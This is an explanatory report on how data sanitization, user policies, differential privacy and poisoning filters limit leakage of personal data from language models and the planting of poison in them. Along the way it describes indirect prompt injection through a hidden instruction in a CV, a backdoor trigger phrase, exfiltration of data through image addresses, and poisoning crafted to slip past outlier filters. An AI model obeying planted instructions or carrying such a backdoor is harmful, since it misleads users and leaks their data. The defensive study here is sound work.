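# Data sanitization and user policies as defences against LLM data leakage and poisoning

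## What data sanitization and user policies are, and what they are meant to prevent

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and coding tools around these models, and private or hostile text can enter these products at several points. The defences that security guidance recommends include data sanitization and user policies. Data sanitization means removing, masking or filtering out unwanted content in data before a model trains on it or reads it. A user policy is a rule about what people may put into a system, what they may get out of it, or what the provider may do with their data.

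Data sanitization and user policies are meant to prevent leakage and poisoning. Leakage happens when a system reveals information to someone who should not have it, such as a password, a company's unpublished accounts, or personal data (information that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other details). In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, classes poisoning as an attack from data to model and the recovery of training text as an attack from model to data. The survey also cites work in which poisoning worsened leakage by making a model more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

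### The OWASP advice from 2023 to 2026

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In October 2023 it released version 1.1 of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. The sixth risk on the list was "sensitive information disclosure", and in its summary of that risk OWASP (2023) called it crucial to implement "data sanitization and strict user policies". Nearly 500 experts contributed to the list, proposing 43 threats and voting until ten remained. The advice therefore has some value as practitioners' judgement, but OWASP did not estimate how much leakage either measure prevents.

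The full text of OWASP's *LLM06* entry is more specific than the summary and does not quite match it. Sanitization there has the narrow purpose of keeping users' data out of the training data. The "user policies" are the application owner's terms of use, which should tell customers how the owner processes their data and let them opt out of training. Such a policy binds the company at least as much as the user. The entry includes little about users' own conduct beyond a remark that people should know how to interact with LLMs safely. OWASP also recommended strict access control over outside data sources, which the summary omits.

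Disclosure rose to second place in the 2025 edition, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. In the new entry, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, OWASP broke the advice into separate controls:

- scrubbing, which means finding personal details in text and deleting them or replacing them with placeholders, and masking other sensitive content before training;
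- input validation, which means checking what comes in for harmful or sensitive material;
- least privilege, which means giving each user or process only the data it needs;
- clear policies on retention, use and deletion, with an opt-out from training;
- guidance and training for users on what not to type.

OWASP also added more complex techniques, such as training on data that stays spread across many machines, adding noise to data or outputs, and homomorphic encryption (computing on data while it remains encrypted). Much of the rest was reordered material from the 2023 edition, including the opt-out and the warning about the system prompt. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the application places it ahead of the user's message. OWASP wrote in both editions that a system prompt can tell a model which kinds of data to withhold, but that the model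 may not comply.

The current edition, published in August 2026, still ranks disclosure second. Its project leads open by telling developers to "[s]top trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," as quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). They recommend building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. For attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input, OWASP advises developers to assume that the attacker will eventually succeed, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

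This is less of a reversal than it looks, because OWASP had already written in 2023, under a different risk, that the LLM itself offers no foolproof prevention and that developers should treat it as an untrusted user. The 2026 edition applies that idea to the whole list. It also gives recorded incidents a quarter of the weight in its ranking, for the first time, though incident counts are evidence of how common the risks are, not of which controls work.

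The list covers a model only as one component inside an application. OWASP has a separate list for agentic applications, where the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects in other systems. OWASP (2026) has also published a guide to data security for generative AI, which covers data from training sets to prompts and outputs.

### How leaks and attacks happen

Memorization means that a model retains particular training text that someone can recover from it. Suppose a plumber's email signature, with a mobile number, appears on several hundred web pages in the training data. The model may learn the signature word for word. Extraction means getting the model to output memorized text. A stranger could do this by typing the first half of the signature, which the model would complete with the number.

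A model can leak data it never memorized, even when no one is attacking it. In one scenario in OWASP's 2023 entry, a legitimate user with no bad intent receives another user's data. This can happen when an assistant has just read a file about the other user and repeats part of it. Cleaning the training data would not prevent such a leak, because the model never trained on the file.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it act against the intentions of the application's developer. OWASP gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling models to describe the candidate as excellent. When a recruiter asks an LLM for a summary of the CV, the summary repeats that praise. This works because the LLM receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and the material to be summarised. OWASP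 calls this indirect injection because the hostile text arrives in outside content, whereas in direct injection users type it themselves.

Poisoning can be as simple as planting false documents. For example, a company could write false documents about a rival's product and put them where a developer will collect training text, so that the finished model repeats the falsehoods to its users. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning, in which the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose an insider alters the training set of a model that sorts loan applications, marking every application that contains the phrase "autumn ledger" as approved. The model learns to approve applications containing that phrase but handles ordinary ones correctly, so it passes ordinary tests and only someone who knows the phrase would notice the problem.

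The categories partly overlap. For example, a hostile instruction in a document that a model will later read is a prompt injection, but it is also poisoned data under the definition above.

### Where the data goes

An insurer that wants an assistant for its claims staff will probably start with a model that another company has trained. The insurer can see little of the pretraining corpus, the huge general collection from which the model first learned language. OWASP names books and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources that attackers could tamper with. The insurer may then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as old claims letters. It can inherit problems at this stage too. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 list treats third-party models, training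 data and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) as part of the supply chain.

Once the assistant is in use, a claims handler types a question. The application combines the question with its system prompt and documents retrieved from a store, and gives all of this to the model as input. It may also add notes saved from earlier sessions, which developers call memory. The model writes an answer, and a copy of the exchange is stored in a log.

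What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it computes with, and all its users share the same weights. Text supplied after training is in the model's input only for the current request, and the insurer can still decide what to include in each request. Most of the differences between the controls in the table follow from this distinction between weights and input.

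| Stage | What can leak | What an attacker can poison | Controls that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Personal data and secrets from web pages and books, if the model memorizes them | Pages that anyone can publish or edit | Scrubbing and poison filtering before training |
| Fine-tuning set | Customer records, internal documents | Training examples, including ones that plant a backdoor | Scrubbing; poison filtering; vetting of suppliers; leaving out whatever some users may not see |
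| Prompt | Anything the user types or pastes; the contents of the system prompt | The request itself, by direct injection | Workplace rules; masking; input validation; no secrets in the system prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Files that this user has no right to read | Files and web pages, by indirect injection or false content | Access control on the store; checks on documents before they enter it |
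| Memory | Details from earlier sessions | Saved notes, which the model rereads later | Limits on what the application saves; separation between users; deletion |
| Logs | Copies of prompts and answers | Future training data, if the provider trains on logs | Masking before storage; short retention; opt-outs from training |
| Output | Anything from the stages above | Other software that acts on the answer | Output filters; checks outside the model before any action |

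Some of these leaks happen during ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence Sensitive Information Disclosure*, from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, describes developers who ask an LLM for help with a fault and paste in logs or configuration text containing a password or access key. The model may repeat the password or key, or a log may expose it. In the Centre's retrieval example, an employee asks a document assistant how refunds work for a certain customer. If access controls and filtering are weak, the answer can include customer details or internal notes that the employee didn't ask for.

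A prompt injection that reaches a memory or document store outlasts the session and taints every later exchange that draws on that store, as the security vendor Invicti points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Output can also leak data without a human reading it. Some applications automatically load images or other resources whose addresses appear in an answer, so an attacker who can influence the answer can have private text written into the address. Invicti notes that the 2026 list now covers this way of getting data out.

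### Two jobs under one name

"Sanitization" covers searching for both sensitive content and malicious content, and a tool that does one well may be useless for the other. In 2023, OWASP listed both under disclosure, with one item on keeping user data out of training and another on filtering malicious inputs to prevent model poisoning. In 2025, it combined them in a single sentence about detecting "potentially harmful or sensitive data inputs".

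A training set might contain a sentence that gives a woman's full name, her date of birth and the clinic where she has dialysis on Tuesdays. A scrubber should catch it. But the sentence is true and its author meant no harm, so there is no reason for a poison filter (sanitization that looks for training examples planted to change a model's behaviour) to flag it. Another sentence might praise a brand of bicycle lock that thieves can in fact open with a pen. A scrubber passes it because it identifies nobody. Whether it is poison depends on who wrote it and why, which may not be clear from the text.

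Another difference is that poisoners try to evade detection, while someone who leaves a phone number on a web page usually does not. Phone numbers also have a recognisable format, whereas a poisoner can rewrite the planted text until it looks like the text around it.

Detectors of either kind are measured by their recall, the share of unwanted items they catch, and their false-positive rate, the share of harmless items they wrongly flag. How useful their flags are also depends on how common the unwanted items are. Suppose a scrubber with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is run on one million documents, 10,000 of which contain a home address. It catches 9,500 of those and also flags 9,900 harmless documents, so roughly half its flags are right. Now suppose a poison filter with the same two rates is run on one million documents, 100 of which are planted. It catches 95 of those but also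 flags 9,999 harmless documents, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Having people check every flag is tedious but feasible in the first case. In the second, the developer must either check about a hundred documents for each planted one found or discard about 10,000 harmless documents.

### Four things called user policy

"User policy" has an even looser meaning. It can refer to a provider's terms, an employer's rules, a set of access rights, or instructions to the model, and each gets people or machines to comply in a different way.

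If an employee uploads the spreadsheet to a chatbot, the provider's terms govern whether the provider may train on it, how long the provider keeps a copy, and whether the customer can opt out. This is the sense of user policy in OWASP's 2023 entry. The terms are promises backed by contract and consumer law, and they limit how data is used after it has left the organisation. Opting out of training does not by itself stop a provider from storing the conversation.

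The employer may have a rule against uploading the spreadsheet. Workplace rules apply earlier than any provider's terms can, but they depend on people knowing them, remembering them and not being in too much of a hurry to follow them. Some employers back them with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects sensitive data leaving the organisation and issues a warning, logs the transfer or blocks it. The user training in OWASP's 2025 entry is also a workplace measure.

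Access control does not depend on anyone behaving well. It consists of rules, enforced by software outside the model, that determine which data a given user's request can reach. Suppose the company has its own assistant, connected to its files. If a junior employee has no right to open the salary spreadsheet, the software never fetches it for that employee's question, so the model cannot repeat its contents. This protection ends if the company fine-tunes the model on the spreadsheet, because the salaries are then in the weights that all users share, and file permissions do not apply to weights. For this reason, OWASP's 2023 entry includes a rule against training a model on information that only the most privileged users may see if less privileged users will also use the model.

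Finally, the developer can write "never reveal salaries" into the system prompt. This resembles a policy and is the easiest of the four to adopt, but it is only more text in the model's input. Text from the user or a retrieved document may conflict with it, and the same input may also contain the spreadsheet. The 2026 list extends the caution from the instructions to everything the application gives the model that the user doesn't see, including retrieved policy text and tool descriptions. According to the wording Invicti quotes, developers should assume that users can discover all of it and should not treat any of it as secret.

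### Guidance from US agencies

In March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. It sets out a common vocabulary that later standards and practice guides can draw on. The taxonomy covers attacks on both predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) and generative AI, at every stage from training to deployment, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*. It also describes ways to mitigate attacks and manage their consequences, and is intended for the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Because "sanitization"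 can mean many things, a company could use the taxonomy to check that its sanitization plan and its supplier's address the same attack.

The second document is closer to a set of instructions. On May 22, 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, released guidance on securing the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. The guidance builds on earlier joint advice about deploying AI systems securely, according to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, lists the guidance's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, along with its recommended controls for four phases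 of the AI life cycle. Data drift happens when the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling the data it learned from, which can occur without an attacker.

All three of those risks concern whether data is what its users take it to be. CISA's summary of *AI Data Security* also emphasises the accuracy, integrity and trustworthiness of what AI systems produce. The agencies and OWASP therefore share a concern about poisoning. However, the three risks do not include disclosure, the risk for which OWASP prescribed sanitization and user policies. Alston & Bird advise organisations to respond by updating their incident response plans, auditing their existing AI projects and setting up cross-departmental reviews.

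## What theory says removing data can guarantee

Deleting a sentence from a training set guarantees only that a model will not learn it from that copy. People who recommend sanitization usually want a stronger guarantee, either that the model never reveals a certain secret or that it contains no backdoor. To guarantee either, the developer has to find every passage that contains the secret or the poison, which requires a definition of what to look for and a detector that rarely misses it.

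### Why no list covers everything private

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can write a definition that identifies most private text. The argument rests on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy consists of information flowing in ways that suit its setting. A flow has five features: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the recipient may pass it on. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. Someone who texts a crisis line expects the counsellor to read the message, and perhaps to call an ambulance, but does not expect it to help train a customer-service product. The paper notes that the Crisis Text Line admitted sharing data for that purpose. Because the message is the same in both settings,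 a filter that examines only its words cannot distinguish the acceptable use from the violation.

In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and he later messages Charlie about it. Deleting Alice's message leaves two others that reveal the divorce. The message to Charlie mentions it openly, but the custody question reveals it only to a reader who knows that custody disputes often come with divorce. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the message to Charlie.

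Treating widely repeated text as public doesn't help. More than 300 journalists corresponded about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on shell companies, for over a year before they published anything. Publication made much of the material public, but the identities of their sources stayed secret. A correct list of secrets made before publication would therefore have been out of date afterwards.

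Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people meant for the public. Later researchers often cite contextual integrity but have had trouble applying it. *RedactionBench* (2026) describes it as the standard theoretical lens for privacy in language models, yet the three main open benchmarks for redacting personal data each define their own labels, so a high score may show only that a tool agrees with the labellers. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing work on LLMs applies the theory without its basic tenets. According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), attempts to implement it tend to fix the norms in advance, taking them from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the researchers' own judgement. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filtering rules cannot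 be enough, partly because people disagree about what violates privacy. These are good objections to relying on fixed lists, but they don't give developers a method they can run on a corpus.

### What lists can still do

The best reply to Brown and colleagues is that many harmful leaks involve plain identifiers. A stranger who obtains a card number, a password or a home address can do damage without knowing the context, and deciding to remove card numbers doesn't require a theory of social norms. Brown and colleagues concede the point for information that is well defined, unchanging and independent of context.

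Detectors also find such identifiers fairly well. In *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, recall was 0.92 to 1.00 for names, addresses and phone numbers, but about 0.61 for hospitals and early learning centres, of which the test set contained only 69. A hospital's name has no fixed format, and it identifies a child only when combined with other details.

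*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination. It cites estimates that gender, birth date and postal code together uniquely identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. A scrubber can delete birth dates and postal codes, but Lukas and colleagues knew of no publicly available tagger that marks descriptions of a person's appearance. A company can therefore reasonably claim that scrubbing reduces the number of card numbers its model could leak, but this does not justify a claim that the model preserves privacy.

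### What an imperfect detector leaves behind

A detector can miss even a listed identifier. If it catches each occurrence of a name independently with recall r, and the name occurs n times, the chance that at least one occurrence survives is 1 − rⁿ. Lukas and colleagues cite a recall of 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers in clinical text. At 97% recall, at least one occurrence survives about 14% of the time if a name occurs five times, and just over half the time if it occurs 23 times. At 80% recall, the chance for five occurrences is about 67%.

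Real errors are rarely independent. A detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it everywhere. In the extreme case, it catches all five occurrences or none, so the chance that any survive drops back to 3%, but if one survives, all five do. The average number of surviving copies is the same either way, but the risk falls on fewer people, probably those whose names are rare in the detector's training data.

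A name that survives redaction may also be harmless. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* examines reports of suspected drug side effects. Of 71 narratives that contained names, 13 (18%) still had at least part of a name after redaction. An expert reviewer found a direct identifier in one of the 13 and an indirect one in two more. The other ten leaks, such as stray initials, would not have let anyone identify the person.

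*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* expresses the same idea as a formula. The risk is the chance that the detector misses an identifier, times the chance that an attacker recognises it as real, times the chance that the attacker gets access to the text. For hospital notes, the second factor may be close to zero if realistic fakes replace the deleted names, and so may the third if only vetted researchers can open the notes. A public chatbot doesn't restrict access this way, so the last factor becomes the chance that the model memorised the name and that somebody extracts it. A detector's recall doesn't measure memorisation or extraction.

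### Differential privacy, and whom it protects

Differential privacy does without a detector. It is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. A randomised procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε limits the factor by which one record can raise the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance beyond that limit. If both were zero, no record could affect the model and it would learn nothing. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps each record's contribution to every model update and then adds random noise.

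If a patient's diagnosis appears in one record, training without that record might have a one in a thousand chance of producing a model that discloses the diagnosis. With the record included and ε = 1, the chance is at most about 2.7 in a thousand, ignoring δ. Unlike scrubbing, this guarantee doesn't depend on how the record is worded, so Alice's message about her divorce gets the same protection as a card number.

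But other people write about the patient too. If five relatives each mention the diagnosis in a separate record, removing one record leaves four. For a fact that appears in k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1 and k = 5, this factor is about 148, so the same one chance in a thousand could rise to about 148 in a thousand. The allowance δ also grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 86 here.

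Differential privacy therefore protects the person who contributed a record better than the person the record is about. Lukas and colleagues describe this as the difference between "by whom" and "about whom". An attacker could not easily tell whether any one relative's message was in the training set, but might still learn the diagnosis. They add that sensitive facts seldom circulate widely, so protecting contributors is a reasonable substitute for protecting subjects, although about 3% of personal details still leaked in their experiments. The factor of 148 is an upper bound. Tighter group bounds exist for DP-SGD, and Brown and colleagues note that researchers often estimate the true leakage to be lower than the provable limit.

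The guarantee depends heavily on what the developer counts as one record. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), Chua, Huang and colleagues counted emails per sender in a corpus from the energy company Enron. The median sender had 2, the average was 13.2, and one had 5,049. If each email is a record and ε = 1, the simple bound gives a factor of 7.4 for a sender with two emails and over 440,000 for a sender with thirteen, which is no protection. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) treated a user's whole history as the unit, because people may type the same sensitive phrase many times. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) also recommends units at least as large as a user.

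Even a larger unit is defined by who contributed the data, who may not be the person it describes. One option in *How to DP-fy Your Data* assigns each email only to its sender. Brown and colleagues found an Enron employee who had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to set up insurance. Under that option, none of the emails are assigned to the wife, and the full guarantee covers her number only if her husband was the only person who typed it. A developer could treat whole groups as units, but Lukas and colleagues point out that nobody reliably knows the groups or their sizes beforehand, and that worst-case assumptions about them badly damage the model.

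Google has trained a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, and the training mixture could include a document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three. For a document included seven times, the simple group bound allows its presence to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, ignoring δ. Google's tests detected no memorization, so the model may leak far less than the bound allows. However, VaultGemma performed only about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11%, against 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size.

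### Poison filters against an attacker who expects them

Poisoned data is also hard to define. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. In the loan example, "autumn ledger" might appear in approved applications because an insider put it there, or because a branch with unusually reliable customers uses the phrase in its form letter. The training set could look the same in both cases. In the second case, an attacker could exploit the phrase without having altered any data.

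One way forward is to stop asking which examples are poisoned and to limit the damage they can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, did this for a defender who first discards outliers and then trains a simple classifier on the rest. They calculated an approximate ceiling on the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) under any attack that adds a given amount of data:

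worst loss ≲ min over models of [average loss on clean data + p × largest loss from any point the filter allows]

Here p is the number of poisoned points per clean point. A larger p or a looser filter helps the attacker. The upper bound covers every possible attack, so a defender does not have to guess which one to test.

The upper bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for error in training to resemble error on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean points that matter. The loss must also be convex, which roughly means that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution when a better one exists. Training large neural networks, including LLMs, does not meet that condition, and Steinhardt and colleagues say their upper bounds would not be valid without it.

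Within those limits, the results varied greatly between datasets. With a filter that knew the true centre of each class, a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s had an error rate of at most 4% under the attacks tested, even after the attacker added 30% poisoned data. The certified upper bound was 7%. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained nearly 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, which gave the attacker far more freedom to craft poisoned data that the filter would accept.

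A real defender does not know the true centres and has to estimate them from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues had the filter estimate them this way, an attacker with 30% poisoned data could shift the estimated centres and raise the error on handwritten digits to 40%. With 5% or less, digit classification remained safe. Calculating the ceiling also requires a clean copy of the data, so the authors recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

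The same three researchers then tested attacks against five common filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). Each filter discarded the most anomalous 5% of every class. Existing attacks, which had not been designed to evade filters, failed, but new attacks designed to do so succeeded against all five. With 3% poisoned data, a spam detector's error rose from 3% to 24%, and the film-review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. Part of the method was to place poisoned points close together, because outlier detectors look for isolated points.

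These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, which real attackers may not. The classifiers were linear, much simpler than an LLM, and the planted "emails" were lists of word counts that a human reader might have found absurd. The result still undermines any recall figure a vendor has measured on old attacks, because an attacker who knows the filter can choose examples it misses. For LLMs, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived even filters given a full description of the attack.

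Even a filter that maintained its recall would not guarantee protection. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, a filter with the same rates as in the earlier example (95% recall and 1% false positives) would leave 50 poisoned documents and discard about a million clean ones. The developer may be able to spare a million documents, unless they are mostly of one kind, such as text in a minority dialect. Whether the remaining 50 poisoned documents can do harm depends on the attack.

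The figure of 1,000 is invented, and theory can't be used to derive a better one. A certificate takes the attacker's budget as given, and differential privacy limits what a record can change whether or not anyone looks for it. Neither can be used to estimate how many people are planting documents or how often someone asks a chatbot for a stranger's diagnosis. Those estimates can come only from incident records and measurements of real systems.

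A newer kind of certificate comes from splitting the training set into separate shards, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. The defender does not need to find the poison or have clean data. Each document is in only one shard, so an attacker who changes k documents can change at most k votes. If 70 of 100 models choose one answer and 20 choose the runner-up, changing 24 documents cannot reverse the result, because each changed vote narrows the gap of 50 by at most two.

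Text generation complicates this because each word depends on the words before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to cover it. The paper distinguishes stability, where the attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, where the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. It certifies the validity of an agent's tool calls against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, it certifies stability over eight tokens, which is a few words. Every model in the ensemble has to run for each answer, so the defence adds computation whenever someone uses the system. The certificates also cover only the data used after pretraining. If all the models in the ensemble start from the same pretrained model, they all inherit any poison in it.

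## Experiments on removing personal data before training

Only experiments can show how often a model repeats a name that a scrubber missed. In most of them, researchers take a model that has already learned general English, fine-tune one copy on text full of personal data and another with a defence in place, and then attack both. A useful defence lowers the share of personal details that the attack recovers without making the model much worse at its task.

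### How a scrubber works

A scrubber starts with a tagger, usually a small neural network trained on labelled text to mark names, places, dates and organisations. Pattern rules catch regular formats such as email addresses. The scrubber then replaces whatever the tagger marked, sentence by sentence.

Suppose the text reads "Ines Duarte moved to Leeds in May. Duarte's landlord sued in June." The developer has several choices of replacement:

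- A blank mask puts the same placeholder in every gap. Nobody can tell whether the two sentences concern the same person, or even whether a gap hid a person or a town.
- A type label writes "name", "place" or "date" in the gap. The model can still learn that people move to places and that landlords sue people.
- A pseudonym replaces every "Duarte" with the same code, such as "Person 17". The model can follow one person through many documents, but so can an attacker, and enough facts about Person 17 may identify Duarte.
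- A realistic substitute turns the first sentence into "Clara Boyd moved to Hull in March". The text reads naturally, and any real name that the tagger missed is hard to tell from the fakes, but the model trains on false statements.

Lukas and colleagues used blank masks in their experiments because these give the most privacy, at some expense to the model's usefulness.

### The GPT-2 experiments

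Lukas and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 that later studies build on. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights, ranging from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The training text came from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of dentists, psychologists and other healthcare providers.

Lukas and colleagues measured leakage with three tests, which differ in how much the attacker already knows. In the extraction test, the attacker knows nothing about the training text and just generates text with the model. The researchers sampled about four million tokens from each model and counted how many of the personal details in the training set appeared. In the reconstruction test, the attacker has a redacted document, such as a court judgment with the applicant's name removed, and tries to fill in the name. In the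 inference test, the attacker also has a list of 100 candidates that includes the right one, so a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. Details that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning did not count as leaks.

On the court judgments, the undefended 774-million-parameter model leaked 23% of personal details in the extraction test. The attacker filled in 18% of the blanks correctly, or 70% when choosing from 100 candidates. Differential privacy with ε = 8, applied to single sentences, cut these three figures to 3%, 1% and 8%, and scrubbing cut them to 0%, 0% and 1%.

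The 3% figure applies only to the judgments. Under differential privacy, the model leaked about 2% of the details in the emails and between 5% and 6.5% of those in the health reviews. The same model had leaked 14% of the details in the reviews without a defence, so differential privacy only halved that leakage, while it cut leakage from the judgments by almost 90%.

The zero leakage figures for scrubbing need more caution because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the training text and to look for personal details in the output. If the taggers don't recognise an unusual surname, it stays in the training data, and if the model later prints it, the taggers miss it again. Lukas and colleagues therefore call their leakage figures a lower bound. They cite work on court judgments in which a tagger found 84–93% of personal details after training on hand-labelled examples, and 77%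 without them.

Scrubbing also did little against membership inference. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.96 against the undefended model, 0.82 after scrubbing and 0.5 with differential privacy. Even if a model trained on scrubbed data never outputs the name in someone's complaint about a psychologist, an attacker might still be able to tell that the complaint was in the training set.

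Both defences made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. It rose from 9 to 14 with differential privacy and to 16 with scrubbing. Any method that withholds personal details may cause much of this rise, because the undefended model's perplexity was also 14 once Lukas and colleagues masked the personal data it generated. Using both defences together also gave a perplexity of 16 and reduced membership inference to the level of guessing, so a developer who already scrubs could add differential privacy without raising perplexity further.

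### A second measurement, on a larger model

In *LLM-PBE*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with Llama-2 7B, a larger and newer model from Meta, again fine-tuned on European Court judgments. Their attacker gives the model the words that come before a personal detail in the training text and checks whether it produces that detail. The attack succeeded 24.2% of the time without a defence, 4.0% after scrubbing and 3.2% with differential privacy at ε = 8.

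Some of the remaining 4% may be details that the tagger missed, and some may be guesses. In a related test on judgments where each detail occurs only once, Llama-2 without fine-tuning correctly completed 2.6% of places and 0.8% of names. For example, a model could reasonably guess Budapest if a judgment mentions the Hungarian police. The gap between 4.0% and 3.2% is too small to rank the two defences.

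However, scrubbing nearly doubled perplexity, from 7.53 to 14.01, while differential privacy raised it only to 8.02. Lukas and colleagues had found that the two defences harmed performance about equally. The choice of test text may explain the larger gap here. A model trained on placeholders is bad at predicting real names, so its perplexity is higher on text that still contains them, even if it handles grammar and legal vocabulary as well as before.

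### Details about a named person

Extraction tests count any leaked detail, whoever it belongs to, but an attacker may want a particular person's data, such as a stalker looking for an address. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this kind of targeted attack. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned each to an invented person, and extended the conversation with requests that needed personal data, such as an email to the person's doctor. All the personal data was synthetic, so the model could not have memorized these people before fine-tuning. Each person had between two and three conversations on average. The researchers included the data in the assistant's replies as well as the user's requests, because standard fine-tuning trains a model directly only on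 the replies.

Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, and attacked it knowing only a person's name. An attack succeeded if the right answer was among its 50 best guesses. On the medical data, it found 15.9% of email addresses and 15.7% of home cities. The same attack on the model before fine-tuning found 7.9% and 11.1%, since email addresses often contain their owner's name and many people live in predictable cities. Fine-tuning therefore added about eight percentage points for email addresses and under five for cities. With five guesses instead of 50, the attack found 4.6% of email addresses, against 2.5% before fine-tuning. Dates of birth hardly leaked.

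These rates are modest, but two results suggest they could be higher in other settings. An attacker who also had a redacted copy of the conversation found 22.6% of cities, compared with 8.0% before fine-tuning. A hospital would create this situation if it published a redacted dataset and also offered a model trained on the original. The effect of fine-tuning also grew with model size. When the attacker knew a summary of the person's symptoms and had five guesses, fine-tuning raised the email success rate by 4.8 percentage points for the 7B model and 13.8 points for a 14B model, but did not raise it for a 3B model.

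They then tried scrubbing as a defence, using Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft that replaces personal data with type labels. Presidio's accuracy varied widely by type of personal data, but was almost identical for the medical and legal sets. It found every email address and 99% of phone numbers. It also found every date it should have masked, but only 13% of what it masked as dates was personal data. Much of the rest was ordinary numbers, including medication quantities, which a medical assistant needs.

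Presidio was weakest at masking locations. Furukawa and Oprea write in the main text that nearly half of location mentions stayed unmasked, but their appendix puts the figure at 38%. Presidio masked 53% of locations with the correct label and another 9% as "person" or "date", which hides the location but gives the model a wrong label. The combined 62% is close to the recall of 0.61 for hospitals and early learning centres in the child-protection reports described earlier, so the difficulty with places isn't limited to one tool.

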